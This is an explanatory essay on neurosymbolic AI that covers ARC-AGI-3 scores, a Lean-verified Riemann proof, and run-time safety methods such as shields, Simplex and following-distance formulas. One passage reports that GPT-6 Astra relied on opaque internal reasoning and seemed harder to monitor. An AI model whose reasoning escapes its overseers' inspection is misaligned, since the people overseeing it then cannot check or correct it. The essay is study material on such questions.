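François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles for this purpose. The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a key, click a cell or undo a move. The games have no words, numbers, familiar pictures or instructions. To take an invented example, a player might discover that one key turns an arm, that the arm pushes a block, and that the level ends when the block covers a mark. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

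The score depends on how many moves players need the first time they play a game, compared with humans. Trying everything therefore scores badly, even if it eventually works. The score counts only moves that affect the game, so thinking doesn't lower it. In Marcus's terms, a good player has to quickly build a cognitive model of an unfamiliar world.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game in it, while frontier models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's analysts read 160 replays and named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model could see what a move did but still misunderstood the game. This failure closely matches Marcus's diagnosis.

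The results then changed within months:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* defends the adapted setup as closer to how people use its products. Neither setup gives the model any information about the games, so even the higher scores reflect rules the model found itself. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer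 moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

This improvement came from having models spend more computation on each problem, not from size alone. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, language models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, even on the first version of the puzzles, from 2019. Marcus and LeCun were therefore right in 2022 that simply adding data and layers would not be enough. But spending more computation on each problem is a general method of the kind Sutton recommends.

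Outsiders also cannot tell how much the scores depend on training with similar puzzles. The Foundation suspects that developers, intentionally or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions of its test. It noticed that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering, which the prompt had not mentioned. The third version's private games guard against memorised answers, but developers may still have trained models on many similar games.

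### Vindication or refutation?

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the September result "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because of how the model played. ARC Prize found that it had turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and tracked the state of play in its own shorthand. One note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and recorded the level, the direction in which a hub pointed and the lengths of the parts attached to it. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and a leading product was now writing them.

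The same notes support the opposite reading, because nobody gave the model a vocabulary of hubs and lengths. It learned in training to invent notation when needed, as Browning and LeCun thought possible and Sutton would predict. *Whither Symbols?* (2025) makes a related argument that neural networks in general now show several properties psychologists once took as signs of symbol processing, such as combining familiar parts into a new whole (a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square).

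Both readings fit the facts. A system that writes down rules and applies them is using symbols, as Marcus says, even though engineers did not have to supply those rules, as his critics say. In the terms Marcus set out in 2022, GPT-6 Astra looks like a system that started without symbol manipulation and acquired it. He had doubted that deep learning could produce such a system. It had symbols invented by people to learn from, however, because the text that trains language models is full of algebra, program code and game notation.

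Smaller systems give mixed evidence on how much engineers should add to a model. ARC Prize reports that in its 2026 contest, the team at Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its model worse and that letting it improvise worked better. This is a small example of the bitter lesson. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder credits to many complementary choices rather than any single one. The files, which engineers designed the agent to keep and the model fills in, resemble the running record that Marcus asked for in 2020.

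Marcus's reading is testable only if some result would count against it. One test would be to prevent a model from writing symbolic notes and see whether it could still master new games. If it could, and researchers found nothing inside it that behaved like a variable, symbols would not explain its success. Marcus would have to agree beforehand on what counts as behaving like a variable.

The rival reading could also be refuted. It would be weaker if it turned out that OpenAI had trained the model on a notation its engineers designed for such games, or if small changes to a familiar game ruined the model's play, as moving the paddle did for the Breakout-playing systems that Marcus cited in 2020. It would also be weaker if a hand-written component kept improving results at every model size, because that would mean learning alone was missing something.

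Marcus himself calls robustness "THE key question" and describes his post as very tentative. He expects trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world and notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works. His record is mixed. Marcus (2024) wrongly claimed in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that the current approach had reached a plateau.

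Marcus has at least made some forecasts that can be checked. In December 2024 he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would achieve ten tasks by the end of 2027. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, reproduces the list, which includes mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours and turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. In September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of the ten. Because the bet covers what AI can do but not how it does it, losing would undermine his forecasts more than his theory of symbols.

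In April 2026, LeCun told an audience that language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Marcus shares that doubt, but the two disagree about how much structure people should build into AI systems.

### A proof that nobody has to trust

Two months after Marcus's post, as Faisal notes, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and states that every point where this function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

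Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language, verified the result. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules.

The arrangement pairs a learned generator with an exact symbolic checker. The generator can make mistakes and try again because the checker rejects any wrong step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked similarly, with a language model proposing proofs that Lean verified, and Marcus counted it as neurosymbolic in 2024. By that standard, the Riemann proof is a success for hybrid systems. But it is better evidence for the assurance claim than for the capability claim. Mathematicians can rely on the result because Lean checked it, but it is a separate question how much Lean's step-by-step feedback also helped Claude find the proof.

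A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the checker being exact. Suppose that a fraction p of the generator's proposals are right, and that the checker passes every right proposal but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then, among the proposals it passes,

share that are wrong = (1 − p) × f ÷ [p + (1 − p) × f]

If the checker passes no wrong proposals (f = 0), nothing it passes is wrong, however bad the generator is. If only 1% of proposals are right and the checker passes 1% of the wrong ones, about half of what it passes is wrong. With the same checker and a generator that is right 99% of the time, the wrong share falls to about one in 10,000. A hospital whose checks miss some errors therefore needs a generator that is already good, while a mathematician who checks proofs with Lean can use an unreliable one.

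Lean can be exact because a mathematical goal can be stated precisely, and whether a proof reaches it depends only on the text of the proof. Failed attempts harm nobody, so the generator can make millions of them. The theorem also does not change while someone works on it.

"The right treatment for this patient" has no complete definition that a program could check. A program can check a dose against a cap, but the result depends on a kidney reading that may be wrong, as it was for the frail patient. A doctor also can't try a thousand doses on her and keep the best. On the road, there are also other people, who react to what the car does. Engineers can recover some of the advantages of mathematics in simulation, where crashes hurt no one, but the simulation has to resemble real streets.

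Even in mathematics, someone must check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In 2024 Marcus complained that human experts had translated AlphaProof's competition problems into formal language. The check is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because readers can compare a short statement and its definitions with the textbook, but there is no textbook definition of "drive safely".

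ARC-AGI-3 falls between these extremes. Its games exclude language and outside knowledge, and they have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The test can show that a model forms and revises theories about unfamiliar rules, but it does not test whether the model can interpret ambiguous sensor data, such as a shape in the rain that may be a child.

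### Which claim the results weaken

The results most weaken the claim that engineers must write symbols into a system before it can handle an unfamiliar world. Marcus's premise that symbolic rules are the only known mechanism for handling new cases also needs revision, because training can produce a system that creates suitable rules as it goes. The broader idea that explicit models help with unfamiliar problems holds up fairly well, given how GPT-6 Astra played. It is still unknown whether such models stay accurate when they meet the exceptions that arise in hospitals and on roads, which was always the part of the capability claim that mattered for safety.

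These tests do not measure what the assurance claim is about. ARC-AGI-3 scores players on reaching a goal in few moves, and they can often undo a mistake. An average score also hides the rare cases in which a dosing system harms a patient. The relevant evidence is how often a system violates a stated limit, how much harm follows, and whether a separate check would have caught the violation.

Learned symbols do not automatically make a model easier to inspect either. GPT-6 Astra did far better when it could keep internal reasoning that ARC Prize describes as opaque than when it had only the notes it chose to keep. Marcus reports that the model seems harder to monitor than its predecessors but also, for reasons he doesn't know, easier to align with what its developers want. The previous December, he had said of language models that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus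 says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

### What a fair experiment would look like

Most comparisons between hybrids and learned models change several things at once. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* comes closer than most to changing only one. Its purely symbolic program solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the program reached 31.53% on the contest's hardware. The neural system alone had won with 24%, but on a different set of puzzles, so the gain from adding the symbolic program is uncertain. By December 2026 the winning entry had reached 91.25%.

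A cleaner experiment would train several versions of a system on the same data, give each the same total computation, and vary only the explicit part. For the dosing program, it could use simulated patients, whose true kidney function the experimenters would know:

| Version | Where the label's kidney limits appear | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only | nowhere | what the model finds in the records |
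| Learned, with text | in the model's training and instructions | the value of the information |
| Learned, with code | in the training and instructions, and in a cap on the output | the value of enforcing it |

The version with text is easy to forget, but without it a hybrid might win only because it had information that its rival lacked. The other versions should also get as much extra computation as the explicit part uses, either as a larger model or as more time to reason. Outsiders should choose the unfamiliar cases before training begins. Some patients should have misleading blood tests, so that the cap can fail too.

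The experimenters would then record separately how close the doses come to the best dose and how often they exceed what the patient can safely take. Repeating the experiment with larger and larger models would test Sutton's prediction that the benefit of built-in knowledge fades. If Marcus is right, the hybrid should keep its lead on the unfamiliar patients. The largest model might also choose better doses on average without the cap but still give more overdoses, which would support Sutton on capability and Marcus on assurance.

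## How are rules built into, or placed around, a learned system?

What engineers can guarantee about a learned system depends on where the rule acts. A training penalty, like the one in the dosing example, guarantees nothing about the next case. Correcting the output guarantees that it is consistent, but it may still be wrong. A run-time check keeps a car safe only if the check's model of the road is right. Traffic lights and braking distances are simple enough to show these differences with numbers.

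### A penalty during training

Suppose a network looks at a traffic light and gives each colour its own probability: 0.8 for red, 0.3 for amber and 0.1 for green. The rule is that exactly one colour is lit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn such a rule into a training penalty by working out how likely the outputs are to satisfy it. They treat the outputs as independent, so the ways of getting exactly one colour are:

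only red = 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.504

only amber = (1 − 0.8) × 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.054

only green = (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.014

These add up to 0.572. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

semantic loss = −ln(probability that the outputs satisfy the rule) = −ln 0.572 ≈ 0.56

The loss is zero when the outputs are certain to satisfy the rule, and it grows without limit as the probability of satisfying the rule approaches zero. Engineers add it to the ordinary training loss with a weight, as with the overdose penalty. It avoids the problem that Browning and LeCun saw in if-then rules, because it changes smoothly with every output. In the example, slightly raising the probability of red would lower the loss, and slightly raising that of amber or green would increase it, so training raises the probability of red and lowers the other two.

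Training would push the outputs the same way even if the light were actually green. The penalty measures only whether the outputs are consistent, so a network that confidently reports red at every green light has a semantic loss of almost zero. The rule can also be wrong. In Britain, red and amber light up together just before green, so a network trained there with this penalty would be penalized for a correct answer.

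The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it can be applied to unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The network reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for one trained only on the labelled images. When they labelled all the images, the penalty made no significant difference, since the network had already learned to pick one digit.

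Rules that connect many outputs are harder to learn. In another experiment, a network had to mark the links that form the shortest path between two points on a small grid. Without the semantic loss penalty, it got 86% of the individual links right, but only 7% of its answers formed a path from start to finish. With the penalty, the share of completely correct answers rose from 6% to 29%, and the share that formed a path rose to 70%. The remaining 30% still broke the rule, even though the penalty was applied throughout training.

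Penalties reduced rule-breaking even less in video of real streets. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) used 22 videos filmed from a car, each about eight minutes long. A detector draws boxes around road users and traffic lights and gives each box any of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 rules for these labels, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Adding penalties usually made the detectors somewhat more accurate but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

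The type of penalty may be partly responsible. Giunchiglia and colleagues used fuzzy logic, which gives each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and there are several ways to calculate that degree. If red has a probability of 0.8 and green 0.1, the rule against both being lit is true to degree 0.92, 0.9 or 1, depending on the version, and a degree of 1 means no penalty. A rule's semantic loss is the same however the rule is phrased, but calculating it requires adding up the probabilities of every permitted combination of labels. The 243 driving rules permit about five million of the two trillion possible combinations.

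Xu and colleagues shorten the sum by compiling the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts. Compiling a complicated rule can itself be hard. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) automates compilation. An engineer loads a rule from a file, and the software produces a circuit that runs on a graphics processor and fits into an ordinary training program.

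Even with better software, the penalty does not guarantee that the system will obey a constraint. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues argue in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) that even a 0.001% probability of breaking a constraint can be harmful in driving. At that probability per decision, a car making ten decisions a second would break the constraint about once every three hours.

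### Correcting the output

A final step can repair the inconsistent labels that a trained network still produces. Giunchiglia and colleagues use a solver, a program that searches for the permitted combination of labels that requires the least change to the network's output. This problem is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but the solver took about a millisecond with the driving rules.

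They first told the solver to change as few labels as possible. This removed every violation but made all six detectors slightly less accurate. It worked better to give each change a price that reflects how far to trust the label:

cost of removing a label = detector's average precision for that label × its probability

Average precision is a standard score for how well a detector finds one kind of thing. With these penalties, the correction never made a detector less accurate than it was without rules.

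Even a sensible penalty for removing labels can lead to a dangerous correction. Suppose a detector gives red a probability of 0.8 and green 0.6, and anything above 0.5 counts as lit. Its average precision is 0.6 for red and 0.9 for green (all these figures are invented). If the penalty is probability times average precision, it is 0.48 for removing red and 0.54 for removing green, so the solver removes red. The output now satisfies all 243 rules, but if the light is red, the car has lost the label that would have stopped it. An engineer who fears missed red lights more than needless stops could set a very high penalty for removing red, which would add explicit knowledge about harm to the existing rules about consistency.

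The driving rules also work only if the list of labels is complete. One rule requires every box to contain at least one of ten kinds of agent, from pedestrians to traffic lights, and another allows only pedestrians and cyclists to cross the road. If a deer crosses, any output that satisfies the rules will mislabel it. Giunchiglia and colleagues did leave out a rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, because real pedestrians often don't. But they tested their rules against the labels in the same videos, so the test could not reveal exceptions that don't appear in those videos.

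*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) packages this kind of correction as a layer that engineers can attach to any network. The layer needs only the number of outputs and a text file of rules. The file for a traffic light has four lines. One requires a detected light to have a colour, and each of the others forbids a pair of colours. Engineers can add the layer after training, even to a purchased network that they cannot change, or train the network with the layer in place. Training with the layer raised average precision on the driving videos from 0.288 to 0.303. The layer's output complies with the rules for any input.

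Some outputs, such as a planned position or a drug dose, are numbers rather than on-or-off labels. *Pinet* (2025) moves such outputs to the nearest point that the constraints permit. The method works when the permitted points form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A dose range is convex, but the drivable space around a tree in the road is not, because a straight line from one side of the tree to the other can pass through it.

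Kurscheidt and colleagues handle such shapes by letting the network spread probability over the whole map and then cutting out the forbidden areas:

new probability of a permitted position = old probability ÷ total probability of all permitted positions

If the network gives 60% to passing on the left, 10% to hitting the tree and 30% to passing on the right, the layer changes these to 67%, 0% and 33%. Calculating the total probability over an irregular area is slow, so the researchers' program does most of the work once, before training, by dividing the area into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. This suits buildings, which the researchers outlined by hand on aerial views, better than pedestrians, who can change the permitted area suddenly by stepping into the road.

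Curved constraints are even harder to enforce. Goertzen and colleagues approximate each constraint by a straight line or plane near the current output, move the output a small step towards satisfying it, and repeat. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, this brings the output within any chosen tolerance of satisfying the constraint. An engineer who needs an exact limit therefore has to build in a small margin.

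How much these layers help depends on the task. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, compare several methods on artificial tasks with randomly generated rules. These are the results at the level of rule density that the plain network found hardest:

| Method | Change in accuracy (%) | Outputs that break a rule |
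|---|---|---|
| Plain network | – | 10.5% |
| Correction layer of the type PiShield uses for labels | +1.0 | none |
| Exact correction by a solver | +3.9 | none |
| Network that predicts the outputs one after another | +7.5 | 1.1% |

The network in the bottom row was never given the rules. It chose each output based on the earlier ones and learned the rules from the training examples, which always obeyed them. The solver's advantage over the plain network shrank with more data, from about 6% with 400 training examples to under 2% with 16,000. Both results fit Sutton's view that built-in knowledge matters less as learning scales up.

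Neither result justifies removing the solver from a safety-critical system. The network that learned the rules best still broke one in about 90 cases. It broke none on the most tightly constrained tasks, but that does not rule out violations in later use. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest using the solver to correct that network's outputs, which would combine the most accurate predictions with a guarantee that the rules are followed. The assurance claim can therefore hold even if the capability claim weakens.

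### A logic program that takes its facts from networks

Even when the labels are consistent, someone has to write rules for how the car should respond to them, for example that it must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the crossing. A logic program consists of such rules and the basic facts to which they apply. In *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), neural networks supply the facts, each with a probability.

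One of their examples is a game with two coins and an urn of red and blue balls. A player wins if at least one coin shows heads or the ball is red. A network looks at pictures of the coins and gives the first a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2. The chance of a red ball is 0.5. The program calculates the chance of a win in four steps:

1. It collects the rules and facts that bear on the question, and runs the network on each picture.
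2. It rewrites them as one logical formula: a win means heads on the first coin, or heads on the second, or a red ball.
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit whose branches do not overlap, so that it counts no case twice.
4. It puts the probabilities into the circuit, multiplying where conditions must hold together and adding where they are alternatives.

The circuit gives

chance of a win = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96

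The circuit also lets the network learn without labelled coins. If the player loses this game, the program calculates how strongly each fact affected its mistaken forecast. A small change in the first coin's probability of heads changes the chance of a win by 0.4 times as much, while a change in the second coin's probability changes it by only 0.05 times as much. Most of the correction therefore goes to the network's reading of the first coin, and after enough wins and losses the network learns to tell heads from tails.

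Manhaeve and colleagues tested the same idea on addition. They showed the system pairs of handwritten digits and told it only the sums. It learned to read the digits and did better than a network trained to predict the sum directly from the two pictures. After a small change to the program, it also added three-digit numbers, although it had trained only on single digits. They also wrote a sorting program and had a network learn when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without a mistake.

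Marcus would expect this success, because the written part applies to longer numbers and lists without new examples. The learned part still makes mistakes, and these add up over several digits as they do along a chain of rules. The network can also get the right sums while misreading the digits, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies this failure by checking whether the rules allow only one meaning for each symbol.

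The method guarantees that the final probability follows from the rules and the basic probabilities, but not that those probabilities are right. It also assumes that the facts are independent unless the program states how they depend on each other, and this assumption may be wrong. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors and each misses one pedestrian in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 cases. If both always fail in fog and never otherwise, they miss the same pedestrians, and the true figure is one in ten. Because the method produces a probability, an engineer still has to decide how likely a pedestrian must be before the car brakes.

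Exact calculation becomes slow very quickly as problems grow. *DeepProofLog* (2025) notes that the underlying task is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, which is generally harder than finding one. For the digit problem, Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues report that their new software on a graphics processor answers a query about one-digit numbers in less than a millionth of a second, but needs 0.05 seconds for four-digit numbers, almost 100,000 times as long. The original DeepProbLog took 0.13 seconds for three-digit numbers, and they give no time for four. *DeepProofLog* tries to reduce the computation by attaching probabilities to the steps of a proof instead of to every possible state of the world.

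In Buleshnyi and colleagues' tests, DeepProbLog clearly beat a plain network when both used small networks, but the difference nearly disappeared with larger ones. An engineer can still read the rule for stopping in DeepProbLog's logic program and change it without retraining the network, an advantage that accuracy scores do not measure.

### Blocking actions that lead to a crash

None of the methods so far accounts for what will happen next. A car travelling fast towards a wall five metres away may not have hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. To prevent this, a safety monitor has to identify which situations still leave a safe course of action.

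Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed such a monitor, called a shield, for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). An agent that learns by trial and error proposes an action, and the shield allows it only if safety remains possible afterwards. A program works out which actions meet this condition by treating driving as a game against an opponent who controls everything the car does not.

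A toy version shows how the calculation works. A car drives towards a wall on a road divided into cells. Its speed is the number of cells it covers per step, at most three. At each step it can speed up by one, keep its speed or slow down by one, and then it moves. The road is slippery, so a moving car may slide one cell too far. The car crashes if it moves further than the gap to the wall. The program starts with every state in which the car has not crashed and repeats one operation:

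new safe set = states in the old safe set from which some action leads back into that set, whatever the road does

Each round removes states that looked safe in the round before:

| Speed | Smallest safe gap at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

At speed 3 with a gap of 4, the car can brake to speed 2 and survive the next step even if it slides. But it would then have a gap of only 1 at speed 2, which round 1 showed is too small, so round 2 removes the speed 3, gap 4 state. A third round changes nothing, so the program stops. The remaining states are those from which the car can stay safe forever.

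The shield is then a simple lookup. At speed 2 with a gap of 6, speeding up could move the car four cells forward, leaving it at speed 3 with a gap of 2. It needs a gap of 5 at that speed, so the shield blocks the action. Keeping speed is safe because it leaves a gap of at least 3 and the car needs only 2, and braking is also safe. As long as the car starts in the safe set and the model is accurate, the car never hits the wall, whatever actions the agent chooses, even while it is still learning.

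*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automates this procedure. The user supplies a safety property, the probability with which the shield must enforce it, and a simplified model that keeps only the features relevant to safety. The software can also assume the worst outcome instead of treating outcomes as random, as the toy example does with the slippery road. A shield can list the permitted actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Listing lets the agent choose the best of the safe actions, while replacement works with an agent that cannot accept a list.

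The computation grows with the number of states. The toy road has a few dozen, but each additional road user with 100 possible positions and 10 speeds multiplies that number by 1,000, so three multiply it by a billion. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model, and the guarantee covers only what the model contains. If the car can slide two cells on the real road and the model omits this, the shield can allow an action that sends the car into the wall. A worst-case model also has to limit what other cars can do. If they could do anything, no state on a public road would be safe, and the shield would have no action to allow.

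In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) propose checking a robot's whole plan before it starts to move. In their example, a robot has to fasten a screw. A planner looks up the maximum torque the material can take and accepts only plans that stay below it. The factory's design files specify the material, but a camera model estimates the screw's thread size with 70% confidence. They state that the check holds only relative to the abstract model and its assumptions, and they have not yet reported experiments.

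### Handing over to a simpler controller

While a shield corrects single actions, the Simplex architecture switches from a complex controller that performs well to a simple one that engineers have verified when the system nears an unsafe state. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His examples include the Boeing 777, which backs up its new flight software with a controller based on the older 747.

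The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (m/s), or 72 km/h, towards a stationary lorry. The simple controller only brakes, at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), and the switch checks the situation every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check. The car then covers 2 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 51 metres to stop. The switch must therefore hand over control when the gap is about 53 metres. If it waited until the gap was 50 metres, which is exactly the braking distance at 20 m/s, any further acceleration would make a crash unavoidable.

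This arrangement makes verification much easier, because engineers have to verify only the switch and the simple controller. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. The same holds for a shield, except that a shield needs a safe action for every state, while Simplex needs one strategy that works from all the states where the switch might activate it. But Simplex is often more cautious than necessary, because it takes over wherever the simple controller would otherwise run out of room, even if a skilful driver could steer round the lorry.

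The simple controller also has to be safe when it takes over. Braking to a halt is usually safe on a city street but may not be in a tunnel or on a level crossing. In medicine it can be hard to find any safe default. For example, an insulin pump that stops can also harm the patient.

### A formula for following distance

When one car follows another, the most common situation on the road, engineers can calculate the minimum safe distance directly instead of searching through states. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, did this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars* (2017). Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model calculates how far back a car must stay so that it can always stop in time if the car in front brakes suddenly.

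The derivation needs one fact about braking. A car that slows steadily from speed v at a rate b stops after v ÷ b seconds and travels at v ÷ 2 on average, so its braking distance is v² ÷ (2b). RSS then combines the worst behaviour it considers reasonable from both cars:

1. The front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after (front speed)² ÷ (2 × maximum braking).
2. The rear car takes some time to respond. During this time it may even accelerate, so it covers rear speed × response time + ½ × acceleration × (response time)².
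3. By then its speed has risen to rear speed + acceleration × response time.
4. From that speed it brakes at a rate that it can always achieve, the minimum braking, and needs (raised speed)² ÷ (2 × minimum braking) to stop.

The safe distance is everything the rear car covers minus what the front car covers, or zero if that is negative:

safe distance = distance during response + rear braking distance − front braking distance

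Let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with an acceleration of 2 m/s², a minimum braking of 4 and a maximum braking of 8. With a response time of one second, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes and reaches 22 m/s:

safe distance = 21 + 22² ÷ 8 − 20² ÷ 16 = 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

If the car responds in half a second, it covers 10.25 metres first and reaches only 21 m/s:

safe distance = 10.25 + 21² ÷ 8 − 20² ÷ 16 = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

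The braking rates matter at least as much as the response time:

| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Safe distance, 1 s response (m) | Safe distance, 0.5 s response (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 76.7 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 56.5 | 40.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 48.2 | 32.0 |
| 6 | 8 | 36.3 | 22.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 26.3 | 12.8 |

At the same speeds, the calculated gap ranges from under 13 metres to almost 77. Which row to use is not a purely mathematical question, because it depends on tyres, weather and how much risk a society accepts. At 20 m/s, a gap of 56.5 metres is 2.8 seconds, well above the two seconds that drivers commonly learn to keep. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into it. A company that wants its cars to drive more like people therefore has a reason to assume better brakes, which shorten the calculated gap.

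A car can follow the rule exactly and still crash if one of the rule's assumptions is wrong. Suppose it keeps a gap of 56.5 metres because its engineers assumed it would brake at 4 m/s² or more, but on a wet road it can brake at only 3 m/s². If everything else happens as in the worst case, it hits the stationary car in front at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h.

RSS also requires a car to respond when the distance becomes too short, for example because someone has cut in. The car must start braking within the response time, at the minimum rate or harder. A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way cannot run into the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than the assumed maximum. Similar rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility. As the word "responsibility" in the name suggests, the rules aim to keep a car from causing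 a crash, but another driver can still run into it.

The main criticism of the formula is that it assumes correct perception. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 15, the formula gives 56.5 metres when 67.4 are needed. If the perception system misses a stopped lorry, the car never applies the formula to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate problem, which they address with redundant sensors and statistical testing. That division is reasonable engineering, but it means a proof about following distance covers only part of what can go wrong.

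Engineers have since attached such formulas to end-to-end systems. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe a guard, tested in simulation, that replaces an unsafe steering, throttle or brake command with the nearest one its rules allow. Their version of the formula leaves out acceleration during the response time, so with the numbers above it gives 45 metres instead of 56.5. The omission is partly justified because the guard also blocks the throttle whenever an obstacle lies on the planned path, unless the obstacle is clearly pulling away. The researchers acknowledge that the corrections are safe only if perception reports the hazard correctly.

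### Guarantees, costs and assumptions

Chiatti and colleagues place soft penalties and layers that rule out forbidden outputs in the middle of their scale of assurances, but the two differ more for safety than their shared position suggests.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | nothing about any single output | extra computation in training, which can be large for complex rules | training cases resemble later ones; the rule is true |
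| Corrected output | every output satisfies the stated rules, in some methods only to a chosen tolerance | a search or projection for each output; sometimes lower accuracy | the rules and the list of labels are complete enough; the correction keeps the right label |
| Logic program with learned facts | the conclusion follows from the rules and the facts' probabilities | exact calculation grows very fast with the size of the problem | the networks' probabilities are accurate; the program states how facts depend on each other |
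| Shield | the system never leaves the safe set, or does so with at most a chosen probability | a model of the surroundings and a search through all its states | the model covers everything that can happen; sensors report the current state correctly |
| Simplex | the simple controller can always take over in time | cautious driving near the limit; a second controller to build and verify | a safe fallback exists; the switch gets correct readings |
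| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | the car does not run into the car in front | longer gaps than many human drivers keep | braking rates and response time are right; perception is correct |

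## What does the safety record of driverless cars show?

Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, runs a separate safety check on the output of a large learned model. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers on similar streets. Their crash record is the most detailed public record of a hybrid system in traffic, but we can't tell from it how much of the safety comes from the check.

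### What Waymo puts in the car

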